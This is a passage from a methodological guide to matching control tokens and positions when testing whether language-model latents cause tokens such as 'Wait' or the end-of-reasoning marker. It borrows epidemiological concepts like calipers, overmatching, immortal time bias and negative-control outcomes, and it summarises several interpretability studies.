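Matching means choosing control tokens that resemble the emitted token in these properties. Exact matching requires the two tokens to have the same value, which suits categorical properties. For example, if the emitted token has a capital letter and a leading space, the control token should have both.

Few tokens have exactly the same frequency, so a researcher can sort tokens into frequency bins and match within each bin. The ratio of the highest to the lowest frequency should be the same in every bin, because the difference between 1 and 10 occurrences per million matters far more than the difference between 1,001 and 1,010. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* uses bins in which the highest frequency is about 3.5 times the lowest.

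Frequency bins can separate tokens with similar frequencies. With bins of 3 to 10 and 10 to 35 per million, a token at 10.1 can be paired with one at 34 but not with one at 9.9. Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each token under study with the available control closest to it in frequency. Even the closest control may differ greatly, as *An Introductory Tutorial on Propensity Score Matching in RStudio* warns, so researchers set a caliper, the largest difference they will accept.

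Medical researchers often match on a propensity score, the estimated probability that a person received a treatment given their background. The tutorial gives the common recommendation of a caliper (the largest difference allowed between matched scores) of 0.2 standard deviations of the score's log-odds. *Optimal caliper widths for propensity-score matching* (Austin, 2010) used extensive simulations to look for the best width. Those simulations concerned treatments and patients, so 0.2 is only a reasonable starting point for tokens.

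Suppose a study covers every emission of a word that expresses doubt, such as "Wait", "But" or "Hmm", and the base-10 logarithm of the words' frequency has a standard deviation of 0.5. A caliper of 0.2 standard deviations then allows a difference of 0.1, or a factor of 1.26 in frequency. A doubt word that occurs 40 times per million could be paired with a control word that occurs 36 times per million, but not with one that occurs 60 times. If the study covers only "Wait", there is only one frequency, so the standard deviation has to come from the controls.

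He and colleagues used a similar limit when they compared correct and incorrect answers. They kept only pairs in which one token's unembedding row was at most 1.65 times as long as the other's. A longer row turns the same activation into a larger logit, so without the limit, differences in row length alone could determine the result of some comparisons.

The standardised mean difference (SMD) measures how well the matching worked:

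SMD = (mean of cases − mean of controls) / √( (s₁² + s₂²) / 2 ),

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two groups. In the example, suppose the cases have an average log frequency of 1.6 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the unmatched controls have an average of 1.1 with a standard deviation of 0.7. The denominator is 0.61 and the SMD is 0.82. If matching raises the controls' average to 1.57, the SMD falls to 0.05. Keeping the original denominator ensures that the fall comes from the averages and not from a change in spread.

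There is no agreed threshold for a good match. *Early Parenting Program as Intervention Strategy for Emotional Distress in First-Time Mothers* notes that some researchers regard a standardized mean difference (SMD) above 0.10 as a meaningful imbalance, while others use 0.25. Each property also needs a separate check. In that study, matching mothers on a propensity score with a caliper reduced the score's SMD from 1.02 to 0.00, but the SMD for irritation, one of the properties used to compute the score, rose from 0.08 to 0.34.

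Matching on more properties leaves fewer tokens. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* restricted every band to lowercase words and gave all the bands the same mix of word lengths, which cut one band from 14,768 words to 703.

### Analysing matched data

The analysis has to account for the matching. *Causal Diagrams* points out that matching in a case–control study doesn't remove confounding by itself and can add a new bias, which adjusting for the matched property removes. The controls are meant to reflect how common the exposure is in the source population, and matching distorts this.

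*Thrombosis after Travel* discusses a study of travel and blood clots that used patients' partners as controls. Couples tend to travel together, so the partners had probably travelled more than the general population. Comparing all patients with all partners would have made travel look safer than it was. The researchers avoided this by accounting for the matching in their analysis.

The same thing can happen with a latent. In this constructed example, each of 1,000 emission positions of "Wait" has a control that matches it on whether it ends a sentence:

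| Positions | Pairs | Active before "Wait" | Active at control | Active only before "Wait" | Active only at control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence ends | 800 | 90% | 75% | 180 pairs | 60 pairs |
| Other positions | 200 | 25% | 10% | 45 pairs | 15 pairs |
| All | 1,000 | 77% | 62% | 225 pairs | 75 pairs |

At sentence ends and at other positions alike, the odds that the latent is active are three times as high before "Wait" as at the controls. But the pooled percentages, 77% before "Wait" and 62% at the controls, ignore the matching and give an odds ratio of only 2.05. Counting only the pairs in which the latent is active at one position but not the other gives the correct ratio, 225/75 = 3. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)* warns that ignoring the matching usually moves the odds ratio towards 1.

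This bias makes a real association look weaker, but it shouldn't create a false one. In *A simulation study on matched case-control designs*, matching alone brought the estimate close to the truth when the exposure had no effect.

Unlike a comparison of odds, a comparison of average activity gives the same estimate whether or not the analysis accounts for the pairs. In the table, the gap is 15 percentage points in every row, including the total. Accounting for the pairs changes only the precision of the estimate. If activity has a standard deviation of 2 in both groups and a correlation of 0.6 within pairs, 100 pairs give a standard error of 0.18. Treating the groups as unrelated would give 0.28, which could hide a real difference.

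Researchers don't always have to keep matched pairs together in the analysis. According to STROBE, when studies match on age and sex, an analysis within categories of age and sex is enough. *Unconditional or Conditional Logistic Regression Model for Age-Matched Case–Control Data?* similarly finds ordinary logistic regression adequate for people matched only on age, unless the exposed and unexposed differ greatly in age. The same approach should work for tokens matched on frequency bin and leading space, which are categories like age and sex. Controls from the same text are more like siblings, who share many unmeasured properties, so those pairs should stay together.

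### The same task with common and rare words

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested whether a model uses different mechanisms for common and rare words when everything else stays as similar as possible. The model had to copy a word from earlier in the text. Each text contained five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, after which the model had to predict the target. All 16 different words came from the same frequency band, so the researchers could vary word frequency without changing the task.

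The study used four word-frequency bands, plus a control condition that mixed the bands in proportion to how often the words occur in the training data. Each condition had three separate sets of texts. Finding one circuit per set in each of five Pythia models, which had 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, gave 75 circuits. The search for each circuit went through the connections between the model's components and discarded those that could be disrupted with little effect on the output.

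In every model, circuits from the same frequency band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, and the 95% intervals for the gap excluded zero. Overlap here is the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. In the four larger models, circuits for rarer words were also bigger. These differences alone are not enough to show that the models have special mechanisms for rare words.

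To test this, the researchers started with the connections found in all five conditions, added those found in only one, and measured how much accuracy improved.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy gained on own band | Accuracy gained on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
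| 1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.76 | 0.73 |

Connections that seemed specific to one band helped the other bands 81% to 97% as much as their own. They were also unstable, since 87% to 93% appeared in only one of the three draws. Most of the apparent specialisation therefore came from the search choosing among interchangeable connections.

Activation patching supported the same conclusion. When the researchers replaced the activation at the last position with one from a donor text, the four larger models produced the donor's target at least 94% of the time. The rate was almost the same whether or not the donor came from the same band.

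Whole circuits transferred better from rarer words to more common ones than the reverse. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, circuits from the two rarer bands reached 92% accuracy on more common words, but circuits from the two more common bands reached only 72% on rarer words. This is probably because the circuits for rare words are bigger and contain most of the smaller circuits for common words. On a second task, choosing between "is" and "are", circuits for rare words weren't consistently bigger, and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

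The researchers also built a positive control to check that the search could detect separate mechanisms. They trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the text determined whether the model had to copy a word from the text or give a memorised answer. Seven models learned both rules, and in six of these, ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different components. The same search then found circuits that overlapped by 0.21 between rules, compared with 0.79 between repeated searches for the same rule. Connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. The method can therefore detect a clean split, although a partial split in a large model might be harder to find.

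The study leaves two important gaps for claims about a latent at one position. It kept or discarded each connection at all positions at once, so the circuits would still transfer if rare and common words used the same connection at different positions. A separate check found small but statistically significant differences between frequency bands in where the shared connections mattered. The study also didn't look inside components, so individual latents could still respond to frequency.

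It did find one clear effect of frequency. When the researchers translated each layer's activation into vocabulary, predictions of common words settled 61% to 72% of the way through the model, and predictions of rare words settled at 78% to 90%. A latent at 75% depth could therefore seem connected only with common words because predictions of rare words haven't settled yet. Either matching on frequency or comparing several layers removes this problem.

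### Splitting tokens at the median

A much simpler design splits tokens at the median frequency into a rare half and a common half. Liu (2025), in *No Clustering, No Routing*, did this with 25,088 tokens from web text and ablated neurons near the end of GPT-2 XL and Pythia models. For rare tokens, 15 to 20 neurons had far more influence than the overall pattern predicted, while no such group appeared for common tokens.

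A median split on frequency creates two groups that also differ in other ways, because the rare half will contain more names, long words and word fragments. The split also puts tokens just above and just below the median in opposite groups, although their frequencies hardly differ. If the sample reflects running text, where a few hundred very common tokens make up about half of all occurrences, many of the "rare" tokens may be ordinary words.

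Liu measured a neuron's influence as the absolute change in loss. Like a change in probability, this depends on how likely the token was to begin with. Lowering a token's logit by 1 raises the loss by 0.16 if its probability was 0.90, but by 0.99 if it was 0.01. Models usually predict rare tokens less well, so the same change in a logit can look about six times as influential for a rare token. This makes the comparison hard to interpret, though it wouldn't necessarily produce a distinct group of neurons. The logit difference would be a better measure.

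An appendix describes a stricter design that defines rare tokens as those with fewer than 100 occurrences in another text collection and common tokens as those with more than 10,000. Each rare token is paired with a common one that differs in length by at most one character and has the same part of speech, place in the sentence and, where possible, grammatical role. The paper doesn't specify which results use this design, and it reports no measure of balance such as the standardized mean difference.

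The other findings agree better with *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. The influential neurons didn't form a cluster, and attention patterns for rare and common tokens correlated at 0.89. Neither study found a separate module for rare words.

### Random words with the same properties

A claim about a group of words can also be tested against random groups with the same surface properties. He et al. did this to find out when the unembedding rows of a Pythia model begin to reflect what words mean. For each of 35 categories from the lexical database WordNet, such as nouns for animals, they trained a simple classifier to pick out the category's members from their rows. The typical accuracy, corrected for the different sizes of the groups, rose from 50% before the model's training to 87% at the end of it.

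Words in a category may also share a typical frequency or length, so He and colleagues added three controls:

- A classifier received only surface properties, including frequency, length, spacing, the length of the unembedding row and whether the token consisted of letters, digits or punctuation.
- Random sets of tokens with similar surface properties replaced the category.
- The category labels were shuffled among tokens with similar surface properties.

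Early in training, surface properties alone predicted some categories well. From step 512 of 143,000, the typical accuracy was higher with the rows than with surface properties. By then, accuracy from the rows also exceeded the 95th percentile for both the random sets and the shuffled labels in 33 of the 35 categories, and by step 1,000 it did so in all of them. He and colleagues made 20 random sets and 20 shuffles per category, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/21, or about 0.05. With 99 of each, it would have been 0.01.

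These controls didn't account for variants of the same word. "Dog" and "dog", for example, are separate tokens with similar rows, and 37% of the category members used for testing had a variant in the training data. When He and colleagues kept all variants of a word together in either the training or the test data, the final accuracy fell to 84%, and one category dropped to chance at every stage.

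A study of doubt words could use the same approach. The researcher would replace "Wait", "But" and "Hmm" with sets of random words matched on frequency, length, capitalization and word class, and repeat the whole search for a latent with each set. If many of the random sets yield an equally strong "doubt latent", the original latent probably doesn't represent doubt.

### Matching on the model's own probability

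Matching on the probability the model gave to "Wait" would remove the effect under study, along with differences in frequency, punctuation and difficulty. Each emission position would have a control where "Wait" was just as likely but the sampler drew a different token.

Suppose a latent is active at half of 1,000 sentence ends and raises the probability of "Wait" from 0.05 to 0.50:

| Probability of "Wait" | Latent active? | "Wait" emitted | Another token emitted |
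|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | yes | 250 | 250 |
| 0.05 | no | 25 | 475 |

The latent is active at 250 of the 275 emission positions (91%) and 250 of the 725 controls (34%). Matching on probability removes this difference, even though the latent is the only reason the probability varies in this example. The latent is active at every emission position and control where the probability is 0.50, and at none where it is 0.05.

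The same would happen with any latent, because once the probability of "Wait" is fixed, only the sampler's random draw determines whether it appears.

This is overmatching, and epidemiologists call the equivalent mistake in a regression overadjustment. *How Dangerous Is Obesity?* gives the example of studies that adjust for diabetes when estimating obesity's effect on the risk of death. Obesity causes diabetes, so the adjustment removes one of the main ways obesity kills. A review cited in the paper classified 34 of 97 studies as "possibly over-adjusted" in this way.

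Blocking only part of the path can reverse the sign of the estimated effect. As the title of *Not always towards the null* indicates, overadjustment doesn't always bias estimates towards zero. Suppose a latent raises the logit of "Wait" by 2 through one attention head and lowers it by 1 through another route, for a total effect of +1. Matching on the head's output leaves only the −1, so the latent appears to suppress "Wait".

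Matching on probability is still useful for checking the code that records and compares activations. No latent should differ between the matched groups, so any clear difference points to a mistake. For example, if the code reads activations at "Wait" itself instead of the emission position, latents that respond to the word will differ greatly. Some latents will pass a significance threshold by chance, so the warning sign is that many more pass than chance would explain.

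The check works only if the researcher has the probabilities the sampler used, after any adjustment for temperature or removal of unlikely tokens. The match must also be close, because within a wide bin "Wait" is still more likely at the emission positions than at the controls. The text has to be sampled, since chance plays no part in the choice of token when a model always emits its top one. Finally, the choice of positions can't depend on later text. For example, using only controls from texts that contain a "Wait" further on could bring back a real difference.

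### Deciding which properties to match

In a transformer, the order of computation settles most questions about whether one thing caused another or the reverse. A latent at layer 12 of the emission position can affect only later layers at that position and at the positions that follow. It can't have caused anything the model computed before it or anything that was fixed before the text began.

| Property | Relation to the latent | Match on it? |
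|---|---|---|
| Tokens up to and including the emission position, with their spacing and punctuation | comes before | yes, if it could affect "Wait" in another way |
| Position in the text | comes before | yes, if it could affect "Wait" in another way |
| Frequency of the candidate tokens in the training data | comes before | yes |
| Other latents in the same layer | computed at the same time | usually not |
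| Activations in later layers | comes after | no |
| Logits, probabilities and the model's uncertainty | comes after | only to check the pipeline |
| Text after the emission position | comes after | no |

A matched property must come before the latent, and it should also be able to affect the emission by a route that doesn't pass through the latent. If a latent fires whenever the text contains an arithmetic error, matching on errors would leave almost no pairs in which the latent is active at only one position. *The curse of dimensionality*, a study of childhood diarrhoea, warns that matching on something so closely tied to the exposure can destroy statistical power. *Selecting Controls for Assessing Interaction in Nested Case-control Studies* notes that matching on the exposure itself makes its main effect impossible to estimate. Matching on another latent in the same layer can cause the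 same problem when the two latents represent nearly the same thing.

If errors could also lead to "Wait" through other components, they are a confounder, and controls may need to be matched on them despite the loss of statistical power. In that case, ablating the latent is likely to be more informative than matching, because it separates the latent from the error even where the two always occur together.

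Counts from the training data, or from similar text by other writers, are better for matching tokens on frequency than counts from the model's own reasoning. Counts from the model's reasoning are easy to get when the training data are secret, but they are partly a result of the mechanism being studied. For example, a model with a strong tendency to correct itself writes "Wait" more often.

Matching control tokens on earlier text can hide part of an effect, because the model wrote most of that text. For example, a doubt latent that was active 50 tokens ago may have produced a phrase such as "I'm not sure", which later made "Wait" more likely. Matching on that phrase is right for a claim about the latent at the position where the model emits "Wait", since the phrase was already there. For a claim that the latent drives self-correction throughout the text, matching on the phrase would hide the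 part of the effect that works through it.

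## Confounding near the end of a sequence

Near the end of most texts, the model states its answer, a special token becomes likely, and generation stops. A latent that is active there could be responding to any of these, and a control position from the middle of the text differs from the end in all three.

### Four things that happen at once

In a chatbot, the EOS token is usually a marker that ends the model's turn. A reasoning model also emits a marker that ends its reasoning, so its texts have two endings. Four things tend to coincide around each one, but each also happens elsewhere:

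| At the end of a text | Where it happens without the rest |
|---|---|
| The end marker becomes likely | Sentence ends where the marker was a close second and the model continued |
| The model restates its answer | Earlier statements of the same answer, followed by more reasoning |
| The turn-boundary tokens begin | The same tokens after the user's message, before the model has written anything |
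| The whole text is available as context | The middle of a much longer text |

The positions in the right-hand column make better controls than random ones. The choice among them depends on the claim being tested. For example, if the claim is that a latent makes the model stop, the main rival explanation is that the latent responds to a stated answer, so the control positions should also follow a stated answer.

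### Counting from the start or from the end

A researcher can match a control position on its distance from the start of the text, its distance from the end, or the fraction of the text completed. These methods give different controls when the texts differ in length. Suppose a model writes "Wait" at token 250 of a 300-token text, and the control comes from a 900-token text. Matching from the start gives token 250, which has 650 tokens after it instead of 50. Matching from the end gives token 850, and matching on the fraction completed gives token 750. Only another 300-token text has a control that matches on all three.

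Models represent both how much they have written and how much is left. *LARFT* (2026) reports that activations at the last token encode how much the model has written, starting from the second layer. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes, which are weighted sums of activations, to predict how many tokens were still to come. On school mathematics problems, the probe for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was off by 37 tokens on average, compared with 70 for always guessing the median and 44 for counting down from an estimate made at the end of the prompt. A latent that becomes more active along a text could therefore be tracking either count.

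Measuring position by the number of tokens remaining causes a problem for claims about why a model emitted "Wait", because emitting it can change the length of the text. A model that would have finished at token 300 might write "Wait" at token 250 and continue to token 450. It then has 200 tokens remaining instead of 50, so matching on tokens remaining means matching on a result of the "Wait". Matching on the fraction completed has the same flaw.

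Matching on the expected length, estimated before the emission, is safer. The researcher can estimate it by averaging the lengths of several fresh answers to the same prompt. When Merzouk and colleagues drew ten answers to each mathematics problem, an answer's length differed from the median of the other nine by 35 tokens on average, so a modest number of samples gives a usable estimate for short answers.

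The researchers also found that the probe's estimate rose by an average of 73 tokens at "Wait", compared with a fall of 0.7 at control positions. The controls came from the same 100-token range, counted from the start. But the estimate was read at "Wait" itself, not at the emission position, and the controls contained other words. As the researchers point out, the probe might be responding to the word itself.

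Length alone can predict some events in a sequence well. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) looked for the step at which a wrong solution became unrecoverable, meaning that almost no fresh continuation from there reached the right answer. These steps tend to come late, and a rule that guessed a late step from the text's length was at least as accurate as any single probe they tested. Anyone who reports that a latent marks such a step should therefore compare it with a length rule as well as with random positions.

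### The answer line

A restated answer can also distort studies of which reasoning steps matter. These studies usually corrupt part of a written solution, give it to a model along with the question, and measure how often the model still answers correctly. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, did this with school mathematics problems whose solutions end in a line such as "The answer is 24". Garcia corrupted one third of each solution at a time by swapping operators and adding one to numbers, then repeated the test without the answer line. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B, a small open model:

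| Solutions | Nothing corrupted | First third | Middle third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the answer line | 97% | 98% | 97% | 21% |
| Without the answer line | 96% | 94% | 90% | 92% |

Most of the effect of corrupting the last third of the solutions came from corrupting the stated answer. Corrupting that third lowered accuracy by 76 points with the answer line in place but only 4 points without it, when corrupting the middle third had a slightly larger effect. The 76-point drop could therefore be mistaken for evidence that the final steps matter most. The model did need the solutions, since it got only 6% right from the questions alone.

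Garcia describes the comparison as covering 300 matched problems, but the detailed results with the answer line come from 100. In some versions, a filler sentence replaced the line, and the filler itself affected the answers. A filler that promised to verify the calculation led a 7-billion-parameter model to put a minus sign in front of 94 of 100 answers. With a blander filler, that model got only 27% right on uncorrupted solutions, compared with 61% with the answer line. Garcia therefore also looked at the 76 problems the model solved both with and without the line. Corrupting the last third of those solutions lowered accuracy by 97 points with the line and 11 points without it. These problems were selected, but the difference is very large.

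Garcia varied the steps and the answer line independently in the 3-billion-parameter model to separate their effects. Accuracy was 95% with wrong steps and the right answer line, 40% with right steps and a wrong answer line, and 2% when both were wrong. The answer line had the larger influence, but correct steps still raised accuracy by 38 points when the line was wrong.

The test with correct steps and a conflicting final answer covered more models:

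| Model | Correct with the right line | Correct with a wrong line | Repeated the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-3B | 97% | 28% | 63% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 99% | 0% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 2% | 98% |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 52% | 48% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 85% | 39% | 30% |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 96% | 94% | 1% |

The effect weakens at 14 billion parameters and nearly disappears at 32 billion, although the last two models in the table were given a milder version of the wrong line than the others. On that milder version, Qwen 2.5 repeated the wrong answer 59% of the time at 7 billion parameters, 6% at 14 billion and 1% at 32 billion. Size isn't the only factor, since Qwen3-14B still repeated the wrong answer about half the time on the stronger version.

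The corruption results also change with model size. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, corrupting the last third lowered the score by 17 points with the answer line and 2 without it. The 32-billion-parameter model solved every problem without the line, and corruption lowered its score by at most 2 points. Garcia gives no matching figure with the line, so it is less certain that the line stops distorting corruption studies at that size. Qwen3-8B didn't fit the pattern, losing nothing with the line and 2.7 points without it.

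The wrong answer had to come at the end to have much influence. When Garcia moved it to a heading before the question, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 repeated it 2% of the time instead of 59%.

Garcia also wrote 60 problems whose solutions have no answer line. Their early steps extract and name the quantities that the later steps use. Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters) solved 80% of these problems with the solution intact, 70% with the last third corrupted and 3% with the first third corrupted. Because these problems differ from those in the school mathematics set, comparing the two sets gives weaker evidence than removing the answer line from the same solutions. But in a further test, adding a correct answer line to these solutions raised accuracy from 17% to 57%, and adding a wrong one lowered it to zero.

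Garcia proposes three prerequisites for corruption studies:

- The model must do significantly better with the solution than with the question alone.
- The researcher must report where the solutions state the final answer.
- The study must corrupt the beginning, middle and end separately.

The answer line can still confound a study that meets all three, so the comparison with the line removed is more informative.

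None of this shows where a model computes an answer while it is writing a solution. In the corruption tests, the model reads a finished text and can easily copy a stated answer. In one test during writing, Garcia stopped the 3-billion-parameter model after each step and asked for its answer. Accuracy was 2% after one step, 14% after two and 27% after three, compared with 56% for complete solutions. The answer was therefore rarely available at the start, but the test didn't examine activations, so it may have missed a partly computed answer that the model couldn't yet state.

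Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, used a test closer to how a model writes. They corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. Gemma-2-9B then reached a wrong answer in 4% of cases on school mathematics and 41% on a set of harder reasoning tasks. Earlier steps can therefore strongly affect what a model writes next, at least on hard problems, even if a model reading a finished solution would mostly copy the last line.

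A patching study could have the same confound as a corruption study. If a researcher patches activations near the end of a solution and the answer changes, the patch may only have replaced the model's record of the stated answer. Repeating the patch on solutions without the line that states the answer would test this.

### Late positions come from long texts

A control at token 500 can only come from a text that lasted at least 500 tokens. Epidemiologists call the corresponding problem immortal time bias. Yang, Burgess and Schooling (2025), in *Illustrating the structures of bias from immortal time using directed acyclic graphs*, explain it by asking whether winning a Nobel Prize makes scientists live longer. Suppose a study follows scientists from the day they publish a discovery. The winners must have survived until the award, often many years later, while the others could have died at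 any time. The winners will seem to live longer even if the prize has no effect.

Immortal time bias can be large. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* (Hansford, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes an analysis of a chemotherapy for ovarian cancer. The hazard ratio, which compares the rate of events in treated and untreated patients, was 0.56 when immortal time was included, suggesting a substantial benefit. It was 1.12, with an interval that included no effect, when the researchers designed the analysis like a randomised trial.

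Long texts differ from short ones in ways that matter for interpretability. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), length alone predicted whether answers to competition mathematics problems were correct, with an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.93 in eight models. AUROC is the chance that a measure ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. But the relationship depends on the model. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) found that unusually long reasoning was a sign of failure in DeepSeek-R1 but barely one in Qwen3-30B-Thinking.

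Some of these differences exist before a text becomes long. *Value Leakage* (2026) tracked models' estimates during reasoning and found that they usually started at different points in short and long texts. *Beyond the Opening* (2026) reports that changing just the first token can alter how long a model reasons.

In a constructed example, a latent responds to hard problems and has no connection with "Wait". Of 1,000 texts, 800 are about easy problems and end at token 300, and the other 200 are about hard problems and end at token 1,000.

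| Texts | Latent active | Still running at token 200 | Still running at token 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10% of positions | 800 | 0 |
| Long | 50% of positions | 200 | 200 |
| Average activity | | 18% | 50% |

Suppose the model emits "Wait" at token 500 in some of the long texts, and the latent is active at 50% of those positions. If the controls come from token 200 of randomly chosen texts, the latent is active at only 18% of them, which creates a false gap of 32 points. If "Wait" comes at token 200 and the controls at token 500, the gap reverses and the latent seems to suppress "Wait".

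Researchers can fix this by drawing controls only from texts that were still running at that point. For a "Wait" at token 500, the controls come from other texts that reached token 500 and continued with a different token there. The latent is then active at 50% of positions in each group, and the gap disappears. *The hazard of using the Poisson model to cope with immortal time* describes a medical version, which pairs each treated patient with someone who hadn't yet received the treatment on the date the patient did.

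A control text that emits "Wait" later should stay in the pool, because excluding it would use information from the future. Requiring texts to finish also uses future information. Merzouk and colleagues excluded answers that reached their limit of 1,024 tokens, because they couldn't know how many tokens remained. This removed 31% to 37.5% of one model's answers on a set of long reasoning problems. Under that rule, a study of "Wait" at token 500 would include only texts that ended within the next 524 tokens. Studying emission doesn't require knowing how a text ends, so unfinished texts can be kept.

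Texts that are still running can differ in other respects. Yang and colleagues warn that selecting survivors can itself introduce bias if the exposure affects survival. Suppose half of 1,000 problems are hard, and a latent is active throughout half of the texts of each kind. Every text reaches token 500 except those on easy problems with the latent inactive. At that token, the model emits "Wait" in 20% of texts on hard problems and 4% of texts on easy ones, whether or not the latent is active. Among the surviving texts, the rate is therefore 12% with the latent active and 20% with it inactive.

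Of the surviving texts with the latent active, 250 are on hard problems and 250 are on easy ones, and "Wait" follows in 12% of them. Those without it are all on hard problems, and "Wait" follows in 20%. This difference makes the latent seem to suppress "Wait". Comparing only texts on hard problems removes the error. If researchers can't easily measure difficulty, they can generate many texts from each prompt and compare those from the same prompt.

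The same selection makes averages by token position harder to interpret. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) found that the average log-probability of tokens rises steadily along a response, and attributes this to the model's growing confidence. But only long responses contribute to the later averages. Following the same responses from start to finish would show how much of the rise happens within individual responses.

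Matching or adjusting for total length can reverse a result or remove it. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) measured how directly a model's activations moved from one state to another while it solved programming problems. In every model, the path was less direct on harder problems. After adjustment for length, the path was more direct on harder problems in the reasoning models, with a median correlation of 0.41 between difficulty and directness, and the two were unrelated in ordinary models. Adjusting for total length is useful when comparing whole texts, because extra length alone could make a path look less direct. For a single emitted token, however, it is better to match on the number of tokens already written.

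### The decision to stop

A claim about why a model stopped is a claim about why it emitted one token, the end marker. The end marker is always the last token of a finished text, so any control from the same text must come earlier. The best controls within the text are sentence ends where the model had already stated the same answer but kept writing, like the earlier proposals that Cheng and colleagues studied. Other texts can also supply controls if the model was still writing them after the same number of tokens.

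The model's preference for stopping can be measured at all these positions, even where it continued. At each sentence end, *ThinkBrake* (2025) subtracts the log-probability of the marker that ends the reasoning from that of the most likely other token. This is the logit difference, with the most likely other token as the alternative. A small difference means that the model nearly stopped.

Qi and Jiang (2026), in *Prune to Probe*, used the same measure with the sign reversed, so that higher values favour stopping. They looked for units in the last layers of Qwen3 models whose removal made stopping more likely after a correct answer. They left out units that the model also needed to complete an answer, which helps to separate stopping from stating the answer. At each new position where the model had stated an answer, they removed the selected units and compared the result with two removals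 of equally many random units in the same layers:

c = stop margin without the selected units − the larger of the two margins without random units.

A large c means that removing these units favours stopping more than random damage does. On 512 solutions to competition mathematics problems, the full procedure stopped 86 early, all with correct answers, and saved 2.6% of the reasoning tokens. But on multiple-choice questions from other subjects, 71 of the 190 early stops had wrong answers. On these questions, the AUROC of c for correctness was 0.502, almost exactly chance. Qi and Jiang conclude that c reflects how settled the model's answer is rather than whether it is right. A study with only correct answers could easily have confused the two.

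The measure compares stopping with whichever other token is strongest. To support a claim that the units favour "Wait" over stopping, it would have to compare stopping with "Wait" every time.

Inserting the ‹/think› marker by hand separates its presence from the model's readiness to stop. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, inserted it partway through the reasoning of four models. Two nearly always moved on to the answer. The other two continued to reason and later wrote the marker again in 16% to 34% of texts on average, depending on the model and the rule for choosing where to insert it. This never happened after markers that a model had written itself. Boxed answers were rare just before the inserted markers but common before the ones the models wrote later. An activation read at an inserted marker may therefore differ greatly from one read at a natural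 ending, even though the token is the same.

Koh and colleagues also increased the attention that later tokens paid to the inserted marker, which made one model resume its reasoning less often. As controls, they applied the same increase to the token just before the marker, the token ten positions before it, and the marker that opened the reasoning. Only the increase for the inserted marker had this effect, which rules out a general effect of boosting attention to any nearby token. The model's readiness still mattered. Among 99 competition problems where it had resumed reasoning, boosting attention to the marker lowered accuracy from 92% to 80%, so some of the extra reasoning had been useful.

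### Readings at turn boundaries

Chat software inserts a few fixed tokens between the user's message and the model's reply. The model didn't generate these tokens, so it makes no sense to ask why it emitted them. But the last one is the emission position for the first word of the reply, so a researcher studying why a model answered "yes" should look there.

In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) read latents at five such tokens in Gemma-3-4B to compare the model's ordinary replies with role-play and stories. They chose these positions partly because earlier work had found that the token just before a reply predicts the emotion the model will express. The boundary tokens are also the same in every conversation, so the comparison needs no matching for token identity.

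But the whole prompt is available at these positions, so a latent may respond to the prompt's wording. To test for this, Danilov and colleagues replaced "You are" with "You're" or "Respond as" in the role-play instructions, and similarly reworded the story requests. They kept only latents that stayed active in at least 40% of samples under each rewording. To study "yes", researchers could phrase the same question in several ways and use "no" answers at the same boundary token as controls. Positions inside the user's message would be much worse controls, because both the token and the available context differ.

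Which of the five tokens the researcher reads also matters. Danilov and colleagues describe each latent at the position where its average activity is highest, which suits a general survey. But for a claim about "yes", only the final boundary token is the emission position, and a latent that peaks two tokens earlier may no longer be active there.

Length still has some influence on a reading taken at a single boundary token. *U-Space* (2026) kept each question and answer fixed and padded the reasoning with "1, 2, 3" and so on. Uncertainty measures summed over all tokens grew with every filler token, while a measure read from a single activation at the end of the reasoning changed modestly and then levelled off. The same padding could test a boundary latent. If filler shifts the latent's activity by as much as the gap between "yes" and "no", length may explain that gap.

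## Negative-control outcomes

Matching removes only the confounders that a researcher can name and measure. A negative-control outcome can reveal others. The researcher repeats the analysis with an outcome that the claimed mechanism can't affect but the suspected confounder can. If an association still appears, something other than the claimed mechanism must have produced it.

*Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026), a guidance paper for epidemiologists, gives two conditions for a negative-control outcome. The exposure must not cause the control outcome, directly or indirectly, and the control outcome must share the confounders of the real outcome. In a vaccine study, being struck by lightning would meet the first condition but not the second, because a person's health has little to do with whether lightning strikes them.

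### Deaths before the influenza season

Many studies had found that older people who received the influenza vaccine were much less likely to die during the influenza season. *Evidence of bias in estimates of influenza vaccine effectiveness in seniors* (2006) followed 72,527 people aged 65 and over during an eight-year period and also looked at the months before and after each season. The vaccine can't prevent influenza deaths before influenza arrives, but poor health raises the risk of death all year and may also affect who gets vaccinated. The table gives the risk for vaccinated people divided by the risk for unvaccinated people:

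| | Before the season | During the season | After the season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from any cause | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
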